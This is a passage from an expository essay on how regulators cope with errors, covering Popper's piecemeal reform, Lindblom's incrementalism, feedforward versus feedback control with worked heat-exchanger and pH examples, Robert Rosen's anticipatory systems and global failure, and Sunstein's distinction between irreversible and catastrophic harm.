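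These advantages disappear when the system at risk is the only one of its kind. No other copy can use the lesson of a fatal error, and the chance that matters is the single system's s/(s + q). Popper, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes, called the evolution of life on earth, or of a human society, "a unique historical process". Trial and error can work on the many species and firms within that process, but not in the same way on the process as a whole.

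Someone with only one system can sometimes take samples from it to create a population for trials. A technician with one culture could put small samples in ten tubes, try a different setting on each, and use the best setting for the rest of the culture. The technician can then tolerate a fatal trial, provided that the samples respond as the whole culture would and nothing can spread from a tube to the main culture.

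### Piecemeal reform and muddling through

Popper's case for trial and error in politics relies on a similar division of the whole into parts. He preferred the piecemeal engineer, who reforms one institution at a time, to the Utopian engineer, who tries to rebuild a society from a blueprint. In a passage of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* reproduced on the web page *popper reality*, he says that plans for single institutions, such as health insurance or arbitration courts, are comparatively simple, and that "if they go wrong, the damage is not very great". He also thought people can agree more easily on what counts as an error than on an ideal, because those who suffer can judge their own condition.

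Popper set further conditions in *The Poverty of Historicism*, in a passage that Econlib's *fine tuning policy* quotes. The piecemeal engineer goes step by step, compares expected and actual results, looks out for unwanted consequences, and avoids any reform so complex that he could not disentangle causes and effects. Popper's conditions cover three of the requirements above, that errors be survivable, visible and traceable. According to the encyclopedia entry *piecemeal social engineering*, he did not rely on foresight because he thought the course of history depends strongly on the growth of knowledge, which nobody can predict scientifically.

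Econlib objects that American health care, which many people consider seriously flawed, is itself a product of piecemeal engineering. This is a fair objection to the idea that small corrections lead to a good system. As in the grasshopper's problem, each repair may improve on the last arrangement while a much better one remains out of reach. The objection is weaker against the claim that matters most for regulation, which is that piecemeal reform avoids disaster.

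In *The science of "muddling" through*, the political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) started from what administrators can do. An official responsible for inflation might in theory rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, then list all possible policies and compare them using economic theory. In Lindblom's alternative, the official takes a simple goal, such as level prices, perhaps qualified by a few others, disregards most other values for the moment, and compares a few policies that differ only slightly from the present one. This needs much less theory, but Lindblom acknowledged that it neglects important outcomes, alternatives and values.

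He relied on other people to make up for the neglect. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, Lindblom argued that every important value or interest has a watchdog, and that governments make and remake policy endlessly. If one agency overlooks a harm, another group will notice and press for a correction in the next round. In Ashby's terms, the watchdogs are the sensors and the next round is the next trial. The argument therefore fails for any interest that has no watchdog, such as that of people not yet born, and for any harm that the next round cannot repair. The method also tends to stay near its starting point, which *Lindblom's lament* attributes to "the persistent pull of the status quo".

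Popper and Lindblom both recommended small steps, and later writers on hazardous technology, notably Aaron Wildavsky and David Collingridge, asked how to keep errors small enough to correct. But a small step does not always carry a small risk, as Ashby's spring shows. Even when smaller steps carry less risk, they may not make eventual success more likely. Suppose each attempt at a sweeping reform has a 10% chance of solving a problem and a 10% chance of ruining the country, and otherwise changes nothing, so the government can try again. The chance of eventually solving the problem is 50%. If a smaller reform has a tenth of both chances, the chance of eventual success is still 50%, and the process takes longer. If it instead has a tenth of the chance of success and a hundredth of the chance of ruin, the chance of eventual success rises to about 91%.

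## Feedforward: cancelling a measured disturbance before it does damage

A regulator that must prevent even the first error needs information from outside the feedback loop, and the most direct source is a sensor on the disturbance itself. A feedforward controller uses the sensor's measurement to predict how the disturbance will affect the essential variable, then computes an action with the opposite effect and applies it in time for the two effects to cancel.

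Heat exchangers, in which steam heats a liquid through the walls of metal tubes, are a standard case. Suppose one kilogram of water a second enters at 20 °C and has to leave at 60 °C, and that the flow varies with demand elsewhere in the factory. Plant Engineering's *Applying heat exchanger control strategies* gives a rule for the steam:

steam flow = water flow × (target temperature − inlet temperature) × Cp/ΔH.

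Cp is the heat that warms a kilogram of the liquid by one degree, and ΔH is the heat a kilogram of steam releases as it condenses. With Cp at 4.2 kilojoules and ΔH at about 2,200, the rule gives 76 grams of steam a second. If the flow meter then shows the water flow rising to 1.5 kilograms a second, the old steam flow would heat the water to only 46.7 °C, so the controller raises the steam to 115 grams a second.

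This rule does not use the measured outlet temperature, so the controller does not need to wait for that temperature to change. Because the rule is derived from the conservation of energy rather than from a record of past disturbances, it also covers combinations of flow and temperature that have never occurred in that exchanger.

### What a wrong model leaves behind

Let y be the deviation of the output from its target, u the change in the controller's action, and d the disturbance. For small changes around normal operation,

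y = G·u + Gd·d,

where G is the effect of one unit of action and Gd the effect of one unit of disturbance. Setting y to zero gives the ideal action:

u = −(Gd/G)·d.

When water flows through the exchanger at a steady one kilogram per second, each degree of cooling at the inlet lowers the outlet temperature by one degree, so Gd is 1. Each extra gram of steam per second raises the outlet temperature by 0.52 degrees, so G is 0.52. If the inlet cools by ten degrees, the controller should add 10/0.52, or about 19, grams of steam per second.

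The controller has only estimates of these two numbers, Gm for the action and Gdm for the disturbance. It therefore applies u = −(Gdm/Gm)·d, and the output becomes

y = [1 − (G/Gm)(Gdm/Gd)]·Gd·d.

Without control the deviation would be Gd·d, so the fraction left over is

|1 − (G/Gm)(Gdm/Gd)|.

Faanes (2003), in *Controllability Analysis for Process and Control System Design*, calls the quantity inside the bars the feedforward sensitivity. The product (G/Gm)(Gdm/Gd) is the ratio of the applied correction to the one needed to cancel the disturbance. At a ratio of 1, no deviation remains, and at 0.8 or 1.2, a fifth of it remains. Feedforward helps only when the ratio is between 0 and 2. Above 2, the correction overshoots by more than the deviation the disturbance would have caused on its own. Below 0, the correction has the wrong sign and adds to the disturbance.

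Moderate errors can combine to reach that limit. In one of Faanes's examples, the action is 33% stronger than the model predicts and the disturbance is 33% weaker. The multiple is then 1.33/0.67, or 2, so the output ends as far from its target as it would have without control, but on the other side.

The water-bath heater that gave three degrees of heating for each degree the bath was too cold had a loop gain of 3, and it left a quarter of each disturbance. In general, a loop gain of L leaves 1/(1 + L) of a disturbance, so a gain of 9 leaves a tenth. If the system also has feedforward, the feedback acts on whatever the feedforward has left, so the fraction left by both together is the product of the fractions each would leave alone.

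| Control | Deviation left, out of 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Feedforward, action 20% too large or too small | 0.2 |
| Feedforward, action 150% too large | 1.5 |
| Feedback, loop gain 9 | 0.1 |
| Both, action 20% too large or too small | 0.02 |
| Both, action 150% too large | 0.15 |

In the last row feedback has contained the harm done by a very bad model, but the result is still worse than feedback alone.

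The textbook chapter *Feedforward Design* explains that feedforward is more sensitive than feedback to errors in the model. Feedforward makes the difference between two terms small, so an error in either term adds directly to the result, whereas feedback multiplies the deviation by a small number. If the heating is twice as strong as the model predicts, feedforward leaves a deviation of 1 in the opposite direction. With feedback, the loop gain rises from 9 to 18 and the deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If the heating is half as strong as predicted, feedforward leaves a deviation of 0.5 and feedback leaves 0.18.

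Skogestad (2009), in *Feedback*, ran this comparison on a simulated process and got the same pattern. Doubling the strength of the action made feedforward as bad as no control but hardly affected feedback. His historical example is the telephone amplifier. Engineers at Bell's laboratory in New York were trying to build an accurate amplifier out of parts whose behaviour varied. In 1927 Harold Black proposed using an inaccurate but very powerful amplifier and subtracting a fixed fraction K of its output from its input. If the amplifier alone multiplies a signal by G, the whole circuit multiplies it by G/(1 + GK). With K at 0.1, a G of 1,000 gives an overall factor of 9.9, and halving G lowers that only to 9.8. According to Skogestad, the designer really needs to know only the sign of G.

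He also showed that feedback is sensitive to delay. His feedback controller coped with an unexpected process delay of one second, began to oscillate at two, and became unstable at three. The delay had little effect on feedforward. So feedback can reduce the deviation to the 0.1 in the table only if the loop is quick enough to allow a gain of 9, and even then only after the loop has settled.

### Measuring it, and acting in time

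Even a perfect model cannot cancel a disturbance that nobody measures. NPTEL's *Feedforward control* points out that a feedforward controller, unlike a thermostat, acts only on the disturbance it was designed for. On a teaching site for process engineers, Cooper and Houtz list what a controller with a single sensor misses in an ordinary heat exchanger, including the temperatures of other streams, the air around the exchanger, deposits and corrosion on the tubes, and wear in the valve. These all affect the output as if there were no feedforward. Deposits and wear also make the model less accurate, because they change G while Gm stays the same. This gradual loss of fit between a model and its system is central to the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen's account of anticipation. More sensors would help, but each would need its own part of the model.

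The action must also reach the output no later than the disturbance does. Faanes describes a process in which hot water flows through one tank into a second, where a stream of cold water brings it to the right temperature. The thermometer sits before the first tank. A rise in temperature there takes ten seconds or more to reach the second tank, so the controller has time to spare and must delay its action so that the extra cold water does not arrive too soon.

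Suppose the model gets that ten-second delay wrong by one second. If the incoming temperature rises and falls once a minute or so, feedforward still removes about nine tenths of the variation. If it rises and falls every six seconds, feedforward achieves almost nothing, and at every three seconds it makes the variation about two thirds larger. For a disturbance that repeats with period P and a timing error Δ, the fraction left over is

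2·|sin(πΔ/P)|.

If the disturbance is sinusoidal, a full-size correction mistimed by a sixth of a period leaves an error as large as the original disturbance. At half a period the error is twice as large, because the correction then has the wrong sign. Timing matters less for a disturbance that arrives once and stays, since a timing error causes only a temporary deviation, whereas an error in the size of the correction leaves a permanent one.

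A feedforward controller cannot act in time if the disturbance reaches the output too soon after it is measured. Suppose extra steam takes 20 seconds to affect the outlet of a heat exchanger, and a slug of cold water takes 12 seconds to get there from the thermometer. The ideal action would begin eight seconds before the measurement, so the calculated controller includes a negative delay, which nobody can build. The course slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control* recommend leaving out the negative delay and making the initial action stronger to compensate. An engineer might also move the thermometer upstream to get earlier warning, much as Ashby's traders cabled ahead about their cargo. According to *Feedforward Design*, feedforward has no advantage over feedback if the disturbance enters so late that its effect shows at the output as soon as at the sensor.

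Feedforward is also limited when the system responds slowly. The ideal action divides by G, so it has to undo any lag between the action and the output, which takes strong action. *Feedforward Design* gives the example of a process with four equal lags in a row. Making its output reach a new level twice as fast as it naturally would takes an initial push 16 times the final one, and making it five times as fast takes a push 625 times the final one. A steam valve that is already a tenth open cannot supply even the 16-fold push.

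Some systems also respond to a disturbance by first moving the wrong way, which misleads a feedback controller and is worse than a delay. In a power-station boiler, steam collects above the water in a drum on its way to the turbine. When the turbine draws more steam, the pressure in the drum falls and extra bubbles form in the water, so the level rises at first, even though the boiler is losing water, and drops only later. If the level drops too far, the tubes below may burn, and if it rises too far, water can get into the turbine and damage it. A controller that used only the level would respond to the first rise by cutting the water supply just when the boiler needed more. Engineers therefore measure the steam flow and quickly match the water flow to it, and also use feedback from the level.

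They cancel the first rise only approximately, because the exact inverse is unstable for a system whose response to the controller's own action starts in the wrong direction. The action computed from that inverse would grow without limit.

### Why engineers add feedback

Because disturbances can get past it in so many ways, feedforward rarely works alone. APMonitor's *Feedforward Control* describes it as an addition to feedback for cases where a measurable disturbance keeps upsetting the output despite the feedback. *Ask the Experts*, in the trade magazine Control Global, gives a rule of thumb that adding feedforward to a feedback loop cuts the error by about half if the feedforward ignores timing, and to about a tenth if it accounts for timing. Feedback then handles unmeasured disturbances, sensor faults and model faults. With integral action, it can also bring the lasting error to zero.

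In a linear system, adding feedforward from a measured disturbance cannot make a stable feedback loop unstable, because nothing the controller does changes the measurement. An engineer can therefore tune the feedforward and feedback separately.

That protection depends on having a real measurement. Some recent controllers infer the disturbance from the output, by subtracting the effect their model predicts for their own actions, which turns feedforward back into a kind of feedback. If the model is wrong, part of the controller's own action looks like a disturbance, and the controller's response to it creates another. *Safety Filter for Robust Disturbance Rejection via Online Optimization* (2024) shows this in a simulation. With an exact model, the canceller removed a regular disturbance almost perfectly, while an ordinary feedback controller removed only part of it. With an error in the model,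 the feedback controller performed about as before, but switching on the canceller made the system unstable. *Robust Online Convex Optimization for Disturbance Rejection* (2024) reports that even small model errors can cause instability when the underlying feedback is stable.

Engineers also rely on error when they set up feedforward. *Feedforward and Ratio Control* advises starting from a calculated value of Gd/G, deliberately introducing a disturbance of 3 to 5% if the plant allows it, and adjusting the value until no lasting deviation remains. The engineer then sets the timing by trial and error. This is a sensible way to use small errors to prepare for large ones, but it tests the model only near normal operation. The engineer needs other evidence to know whether the same settings hold for a disturbance of 50%.

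An engineer who doubts the model can under-correct on purpose. If the correction could be up to three times the right size, Faanes's rule is to scale it by two thirds. The correction is then at most twice the right size, so feedforward can never do worse than no control. The drawback is that a third of the deviation remains when the model is exactly right.

### How good the model has to be

The accuracy that feedforward needs depends on how large the disturbance is compared with the deviation the system can tolerate. If a disturbance would push the output to 100 times its permitted deviation, feedforward alone has to cancel 99% of it. In an example of about this size, Faanes considers an action 10% stronger and a disturbance 10% weaker than the model predicts. Feedforward then leaves the output at 20 times the limit, but it still greatly reduces the work left to the feedback controller, which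 Faanes estimates can be a fifth as fast as it would have to be without feedforward.

Neither feedforward nor feedback comes close to controlling the neutralisation of a strong acid by itself. Faanes considers a plant that mixes five litres of acid a second with an equal flow of strong base and must discharge the mixture at a pH between 6 and 8. If the acid becomes 50% stronger, the mixture reaches about 2.5 million times the permitted concentration. Feedforward alone would therefore need an error below one part in 2.5 million, and ordinary flow meters are far less accurate than that. Feedback alone is far too slow. With a mixing tank that holds 1,000 seconds' worth of flow, the pH leaves its limits in 0.4 milliseconds, but the feedback loop takes ten seconds to respond. A single tank large enough to keep the pH within limits for those ten seconds would hold about 800,000 cubic metres.

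Buffers in series solve the problem. Faanes's formula for the total volume of n equal tanks, each with its own feedback controller, is

V = 2·q·n·θ·k^(1/n),

where q is the flow, θ the delay in each tank, and k the ratio of the uncorrected deviation to the permitted one. For three tanks this comes to about 81 cubic metres. Each tank has to reduce the deviation by a factor of only about 136, because the three factors multiply in the same way as those of feedforward and feedback.

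More generally, Faanes divides disturbances by speed. The process itself smooths out the fastest ones, as a large tank does, and feedback corrects the slow ones. Feedforward or an extra buffer is for those in between, which are too slow for the process to absorb and too fast for feedback to correct. In that range, feedback can't make up for a bad model.

We can use the same ratio to work out how accurate a regulator's model must be to prevent a fatal deviation. In the water bath with integral action, a three-degree draught took the water from 36.5 to 33.5 °C before the first correction, and the culture died at 34 °C. Suppose a sensor at the window now detects the draught and the heater responds in time, but with 20% too little heat. The water falls only to 35.9 °C, and the integrator then removes the remaining 0.6 degrees. The culture would survive even if feedforward cancelled just over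 a sixth of the draught's effect. A crude model is enough because it only has to keep the culture alive until feedback can correct the remaining error.

With a ten-degree draught, the culture can still lose no more than 2.5 degrees, so feedforward has to cancel over three quarters of the disturbance at the first attempt. With a fifty-degree draught, it has to cancel over 95%. Larger disturbances therefore require a more accurate model, but it is less likely that anyone has been able to tune the model on disturbances of that size. Even the three-degree draught kills the culture if it comes through a window with no sensor, however good the model is.

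## Robert Rosen's theory of anticipatory systems

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen (1934–1998) studied systems that contain their own predictive models, and asked what happens to them when the model stops fitting the world. An engineer can retune a feedforward controller when deposits in the heat exchanger make its model inaccurate, but a tree that prepares for winter has nobody to retune it. Rosen took up the subject in 1972 at the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions, a policy institute in California whose fellows wanted to know how planning could go wrong. He wrote his main work on it, *Anticipatory Systems*, in the first half of 1979. The book first appeared in 1985, and a second edition followed in 2012.

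Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself, its environment or both, and changes state now "in accord with the model's predictions pertaining to a later instant" (quoted in Poli, 2014, *An Introduction to the Ontology of Anticipation*). Rosen thought that much, if not most, biological behaviour met this definition, from molecules to whole organisms, and that social and political activity did too. He wanted to know what follows from having such a model, whether or not it is a good one.

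### Acting on a state that has not happened yet

Ashby's regulator that responds to the cause need not predict anything. A switch on the laboratory door could run the heater for two minutes and twenty seconds whenever a flask comes in. It would act in time, but nothing in it represents the temperature the bath would later reach. A technician who works out that the bath would settle at 33.7 °C, and heats it for that reason, is anticipatory in Rosen's sense. The switch and the technician behave alike until the flask's effect on the bath changes. If a colleague wraps the flask in insulation, the technician can predict that it will draw heat more slowly, and so spread the heating over a longer time, while the switch runs the heater exactly as before.

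Rosen's general scheme has a system that needs protection, a model of it that runs faster than real time, and effectors that can act on the system or its surroundings. Each possible state of the system is either desirable or undesirable. The effectors do nothing while the model stays in desirable states, but they change the system's course when the model enters an undesirable one. If the model takes one second to simulate the next ten minutes, it can reach an undesirable state almost ten minutes before the system would.

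The slower the effectors, the further ahead the model must predict. Suppose the bath is cooling by 0.1 °C a minute and new heat takes three minutes to have any effect. A thermostat that switches on at 36 °C lets the water fall to 35.7 °C. A regulator that predicts the temperature three minutes ahead switches on at 36.3 °C, and the water stops cooling at 36 °C. The model must also take account of the new heating, or it will keep predicting a fall below 36 °C after that danger has passed.

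Rosen knew that the word "anticipation" would alarm scientists. Strictly, he wrote, an anticipatory system is one whose present change depends on future circumstances, and science had excluded such systems because a cause cannot come after its effect. A system with a predictive model avoids this problem because it responds to the model's present output, which depends only on the present and the past. Louie (2010), in *Robert Rosen's anticipatory systems*, likewise holds that anticipatory systems do not violate causality. For example, if a technician heats a bath because she expects a flask at nine, and the flask never comes, its arrival cannot have caused the heating.

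Some of Rosen's followers have been less careful. Tanaka (1992), in *Anticipatory system and Systems failures*, writes that anticipatory systems "clearly violate the principles of causality". Rosen's daughter Judith, in her preface to *Anticipatory Systems*, says that the future is as powerful a cause of the behaviour of living things as the past, but this is true only of predictions about the future.

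Daniel Dubois, who organised a series of conferences on the subject in Liège, calls Rosen's kind of anticipation "weak" because it relies on a model. In "strong" anticipation the system uses itself to construct its future states. One of his examples modifies a standard equation for the size of a population, x(t+1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t)), in which present crowding limits growth. Dubois lets the next generation's crowding limit it instead:

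x(t+1) = a·x(t)·(1 − x(t+1)).

With a = 4 the standard equation fluctuates chaotically, while the modified one settles at 0.75. But solving the modified equation for x(t+1) gives

x(t+1) = a·x(t)/(1 + a·x(t)),

and the future value has disappeared from the right-hand side. The equation describes a different and steadier rule for responding to the present, so strong anticipation of this kind gives a regulator no extra information about what is coming.

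### The modelling relation

Robert Rosen explained what makes one thing a model of another with a loop of four arrows, which Judith Rosen (2022) describes in *Robert Rosen's Anticipatory Systems Theory*. The first arrow is causation, which carries the natural system from one state to the next. The second is encoding, in which someone observes the system and describes it in a formal system, such as a set of equations. The third is inference within the formal system. The fourth is decoding, which turns the result into a prediction to compare with what the natural system does. If the prediction reached through encoding, inference and decoding matches the state that causation produces, the formal system is a model of the natural one.

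In the water bath example, the technician encodes the ice as a mass of 1 kilogram and a temperature of 0 °C. The technician then infers that melting it and warming the meltwater to 37 °C takes 489 kilojoules, and decodes this into an instruction to run the one-kilowatt heater for about eight minutes. If the bath is at 37 °C once the ice has melted and warmed, the prediction matches the outcome.

So far this is the same requirement as Heylighen and Joslyn's, that predicting should give the same result as waiting to see. In his later work Rosen added a requirement about how the formal system reaches that result. A simulation reproduces a system's behaviour by any means that work, whereas in a model each step of the inference corresponds to something in the causes of that behaviour. Ptolemy's astronomy is a simulation, because an astronomer can match a planet's path as closely as desired by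 putting circles on circles, but none of the circles stands for anything that moves the planet. The technician's chart of past flasks is also a simulation. The calculation for the ice is a model, with one term for melting and another for warming, so the technician can change either to suit a new case.

The difference matters when one cause changes by itself. Rosen's idea of a model is therefore close to comprehension, and it is more demanding than the weak sense in which Conant and Ashby showed that every good regulator must be a model.

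He also argued that no computer could fully reproduce a living organism. Chu and Ho disputed his proof in 2006, and Louie defended it the next year. His account of regulation does not depend on who was right.

### A metabolic pathway and a tree

Rosen's simplest example of an anticipatory system is forward activation. A cell turns one substance into another through a chain of steps, each with its own enzyme, and in some chains an early substance also activates an enzyme much further along. When the early substance increases, the later enzyme becomes more active in time to process the extra material. In glycolysis, the pathway by which cells break down sugar, fructose 1,6-bisphosphate activates pyruvate kinase, which acts several steps later.

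Suppose that 10 units of the last intermediate substance form every second, and that the last enzyme removes it at a rate k times the amount present, c. The amount settles where formation equals removal:

10 = k·c.

With k at 1 per second, c is 10 units. If the supply at the start of the chain doubles, the intermediate will soon form at 20 units a second, and c will rise to 20 if k stays the same. But if the early substance has doubled k by then, c stays at 10, even though nothing in the cell measures c. The activation must take as long to build up as the material takes to arrive, or the enzyme will drain the intermediate too soon.

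This is feedforward, and the early substance is the first sign of the disturbance itself. In Rosen's other well-known example, a tree sheds its leaves in autumn in response to the shortening of the days, which does the leaves little harm. Suppose the tree needs three weeks to withdraw the nutrients from its leaves and drop them, and that frost usually comes on 1 November. A tree that waited for frost would lose the nutrients, but one that starts when there are eleven and a half hours of daylight, around 5 October in much of the temperate north, finishes by 26 October. There is no frost to detect on 5 October, but the tree can prepare because, in its native climate, days of that length have reliably come a few weeks before frost.

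Trees that responded to short days left more descendants, so today's trees have inherited a past correlation. Natural selection had no information about this year's frost, and critics can object that the tree's response is therefore not prediction. But meteorologists' forecasts also rely on the past. A better reason to separate the two is that a meteorologist's model represents moving masses of air, so the meteorologist can predict an early frost in an unusual year, whereas the tree responds at the same day length every year. By Rosen's later standard, the tree has a simulation of the seasons rather than a model of them.

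Rosen's theory therefore uses "model" in two senses, and only the strong one requires a grasp of causes. Using the weak sense, he can find anticipation throughout biology, and experiments have found similar preparation in microorganisms. The examples show that organisms can anticipate without grasping causes, much as Dennett would expect.

In his prolegomena to the book's second edition, the anticipation researcher Mihai Nadin counts only two reviews. Minch, then a graduate student, called the book radical and profound, while the Hungarian control scientist Vámos found nothing new in it. Vámos had a point about forward activation, because control engineers already knew feedforward well. Rosen's account of how anticipatory systems fail is more original.

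### How the whole can fail when no part has

A model includes only some of the influences on a system, while the system remains open to all of them. The model's predictions hold as long as the omitted influences stay as they were when the model was made. Judith Rosen concludes that every model eventually becomes unreliable, and that its output doesn't show when this has happened. But a good model of the planets' orbits stays reliable for thousands of years. How far a regulator can rely on its model depends on how fast its surroundings change compared with how fast it can revise the model.

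The metabolic pathway shows what happens if a system cannot revise its model at all. Suppose a neighbouring pathway begins to divert half the material before it reaches the last step. The table gives the amount of the last intermediate, which should be 10 units, under three ways of controlling the last enzyme. With feedback, the enzyme's activity (k) follows the amount of the intermediate (c), so that k = c/10.

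| Control of the last enzyme | Normal | Supply doubled | Half diverted | Supply doubled and half diverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| Forward activation | 10 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Feedback | 10 | 14.1 | 7.1 | 10 |

Forward activation fully offsets the disturbance for which it evolved but does nothing to offset the diversion. When both changes occur together, it does harm, because the doubled supply would have made up for the diverted material without the enzyme's response. Feedback partly offsets each change.

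The diversion could also grow slowly. If it takes two percentage points more of the material each year and the cell needs at least 8 units of the intermediate, forward activation keeps the cell alive for ten years and then fails. A biochemist who tested each enzyme in the pathway separately would find it working as it did at the start.

Rosen called this global failure. In *Cells and Senescence* (1978), which the blog post *Vintage biological frameworks* (2024) excerpts, he wrote that interacting elements can "fail in some global sense without any component subsystem failing". The model is a component, but it has not failed, because it works exactly as it did when its predictions were right. The fault lies in the relation between the model and the world, so inspecting the model alone cannot find it.

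In her preface to *Anticipatory Systems*, Judith Rosen notes that many of the flowers people in western New York buy as annuals are perennials from places without a hard winter. Native plants begin to go dormant in mid to late August, in response to cues such as day length, but the imported ones keep blooming until the first freeze kills them. The imported plants are healthy, but their response to the seasons suits a different climate. Growers exploit the same weakness to make poinsettias bloom for Christmas, by imitating the conditions that precede their natural flowering.

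A regulator can also fail in a world that has not changed, if its model lumps together situations that call for different actions. Tanaka separates this kind of failure from the kind Rosen described, and gives a condition for avoiding it. Imagine a regulator that observes the world once and from then on uses its internal model to get from each action to the next. Let Φ(s) be the one right action in state s, and α(s) the state that follows s. If the first action is right, the regulator can go on choosing correctly only if

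Φ(s) = Φ(s′) implies Φ(α(s)) = Φ(α(s′)).

In words, two states that call for the same action now must not call for different actions at the next step. The water bath breaks this condition if flasks arrive at nine on weekdays but not on holidays. At one minute to nine, the right action on both kinds of day is to leave the heater off, but at nine the right action depends on the day. A regulator whose model starts only from its last action must get one of the two wrong, but one that also tracks the calendar can get both right.

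### Global failure as a theory of ageing

Rosen's 1978 paper *Feedforwards and Global System Failure* offered this mechanism as an explanation of ageing, and he returned to the idea in the sixth chapter of his book. An organism depends on many anticipatory controls that it cannot revise. As conditions inside the body change over the years, the controls suit those conditions less well, and the organism eventually fails as a whole. On this account, it would age even if every cell stayed in working order.

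Some evidence in *Cells and Senescence* suggests that a cell's fate depends on its relations with other cells. One team could not keep normal human epithelium, the tissue that lines organs, alive in culture after separating it from its supporting tissue, but kept the two alive together for years. This shows that the connections matter, but not that the cells contain predictive models or that such models drift. Rosen also complained that both the experiments and the theories of ageing were so flexible that every observation could fit every theory, which is as much a problem for his theory as for its rivals.

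Later work has mostly looked for damage in the parts. *Entropy Explains Aging, Genetic Determinism Explains Longevity* attributes ageing to molecules losing their structure. It holds that a complex body fails first at its weakest link, which would mean that parts fail before the whole does. In developed countries, it says, the weakest links are the cells of the blood vessels and the cells most prone to cancer.

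*A Tissue Engineered Model of Aging* is closer to Rosen in spirit. It points out that organisms do not die because they run out of cells, and it treats ageing as a property of the whole system. The underlying theory describes the body as a network of interdependent parts, where a part malfunctions when those it relies on do. Failures spread until the whole network suddenly collapses. But the collapse begins with the failure of particular parts, and nothing in the theory requires an outdated model.

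The pattern of deaths gives Rosen's theory little support either. In many species, the risk of dying rises almost exponentially with age for most of adult life, a regularity known as the Gompertz law. *The Gompertz Law emerges naturally from the inter-dependencies between sub-components* describes several earlier models that produce this curve from accumulated damage or lost reserves. In one, worn-out cells accumulate as the body's repair mechanisms become saturated, and death follows when the cells reach a fatal density. The curve is therefore not evidence for drifting models, since ordinary damage can produce it.

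Rosen also proposed that closed cycles of repair are a general feature of life, an idea that might have led to a theory of ageing. A body needs mechanisms to repair damage, further mechanisms to repair those, and so on without end, unless some of them can repair one another in a closed cycle. *Robustness during Aging* notes that Rosen never specifically applied this idea to ageing, and that nobody yet knows whether repair mechanisms can form such a cycle.

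A convincing test of global failure would need an old organism that was failing even though its parts, examined separately, were as good as those of a young one. Rosen suggested starting with something simpler, such as a population of coupled oscillators. Pacemaker cells, for example, can stop beating together because the coupling between them has become too weak, even though each cell still beats. Studying such cells would at least separate a fault in the connections from a fault in the cells. Global failure is well established as a way for a regulator to fail, as the garden plants show, but as an account of ageing it remains a conjecture with little support.

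### Keeping the model up to date

If a fixed model leads to global failure, the obvious remedy is to revise it. Tanaka argues that a regulator therefore needs one process that uses its internal model and another that improves it, and that the second can use information from past failures. This brings back error control at a higher level, where the error is the gap between what the model predicted and what happened.

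The arrangement works if the first gaps are small. A technician who follows the chart and finds the bath half a degree too cold can correct the chart before the next flask. A driver whose satellite navigation shows a new road as open country loses a few minutes. But Judith Rosen points out that if a landslide has carried away a mountain road, the same outdated map could send the driver over the edge in the dark.

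She thinks human intelligence evolved partly because it lets people notice errors in their predictions and rebuild their models within a lifetime. Most organisms cannot do this, and only natural selection can revise their models. A tropical plant in a New York garden, for example, gets no sign that its model is wrong until frost kills it.

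## What makes an error irreversible

Whether an error is irreversible depends on what someone wants back and what they can do to get it. A tropical plant killed by frost does not recover when the weather warms up. A gardener who only wanted flowers in the bed can fix the error within a week by buying a replacement from the garden centre, but nothing can replace the plant if it was a cutting from a grandmother's garden that no longer exists.

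### No way back, or none worth taking

In the strict sense, an error is irreversible if no sequence of available actions leads from the state after it to the state before it. Entering a trap is always irreversible, since a system cannot leave a trap. But many irreversible steps don't lead to a trap. For example, someone who has lost a wisdom tooth cannot grow it back, but they can still eat, speak and do everything else they want.

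An error is irreversible in the practical sense when it can be undone, but only at too great a cost or too slowly. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, suggests that this kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree. People can restore even lost forests, so the question is usually how much restoration would cost. Suppose an error costs L to live with and c to undo. Whoever bears the cost will choose the cheaper course, so the error costs them the smaller of L and c. As c rises, being able to undo the error gives less protection, and once c is above L it gives none. Delay has a similar effect. Some greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries, so their eventual decline does not help the people who suffer from the warming in the meantime.

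A regulator usually needs a practical definition of irreversibility. In this sense, an error is irreversible if the regulator cannot recover its earlier range of options soon enough and with acceptable losses.

Physicists use "irreversible" differently. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses, and asks whether each only describes the world or partly evaluates it. Once a cold flask and a warm bath have reached the same temperature, they will not return to their original temperatures by themselves, so the process is thermodynamically irreversible. This need not matter to a technician, who can restore both temperatures with a heater and a refrigerator, using some electricity.

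Whether the death of the culture in the bath can be reversed depends on what people value about the culture and what means they have to replace it. If the laboratory wants a living culture of that strain and has a frozen stock, it can grow another in a few days. If the culture had spent three months adapting to an unusual diet, replacing it takes three months. The laboratory may accept that delay, but a student whose thesis is due in four weeks cannot. If the culture carried a mutation that nobody had copied, the laboratory cannot recover it with any amount of money or time, though a frozen sample would have made the same death trivial.

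Sometimes an error is irreversible because people are unwilling to reverse it, even though they could. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study a project's environmental effects before committing to it. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, argued that an agency that skips this study does harm even before the project damages the environment, because officials are less likely to abandon a nearly finished project than one they have just begun. Sunstein interprets an injunction in such a case as protecting the officials' ability to change course.

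### Irreversible errors and catastrophic ones

An error is catastrophic if the loss is very large, whether or not anyone can undo it. An error can therefore be irreversible, catastrophic, or both.

| | Small loss | Very large loss |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | The water bath cools to 35 °C for a minute. | An operator drains a city's reservoir by mistake, and rain refills it over a year. |
| Irreversible | A dentist removes a healthy wisdom tooth. | A company clears the last forest in which a species lives. |

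The city that loses its reservoir has a terrible year, but it can repair the valves, retrain the operator, and have water again. A poorer city might not survive the year, because its people would leave and its businesses would close, making the same loss irreversible.

Small irreversible errors can add up, even if each one does little harm. Clearing one hectare of an ancient forest may hardly matter, and the decision to do it may not look serious, but a thousand such decisions can remove the whole forest.

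In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) proposes one precautionary principle for irreversible harm and another for catastrophe. Under the first, regulators should pay to keep the ability to prevent a harm later when its size and likelihood are unknown. Under the second, they should take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible.

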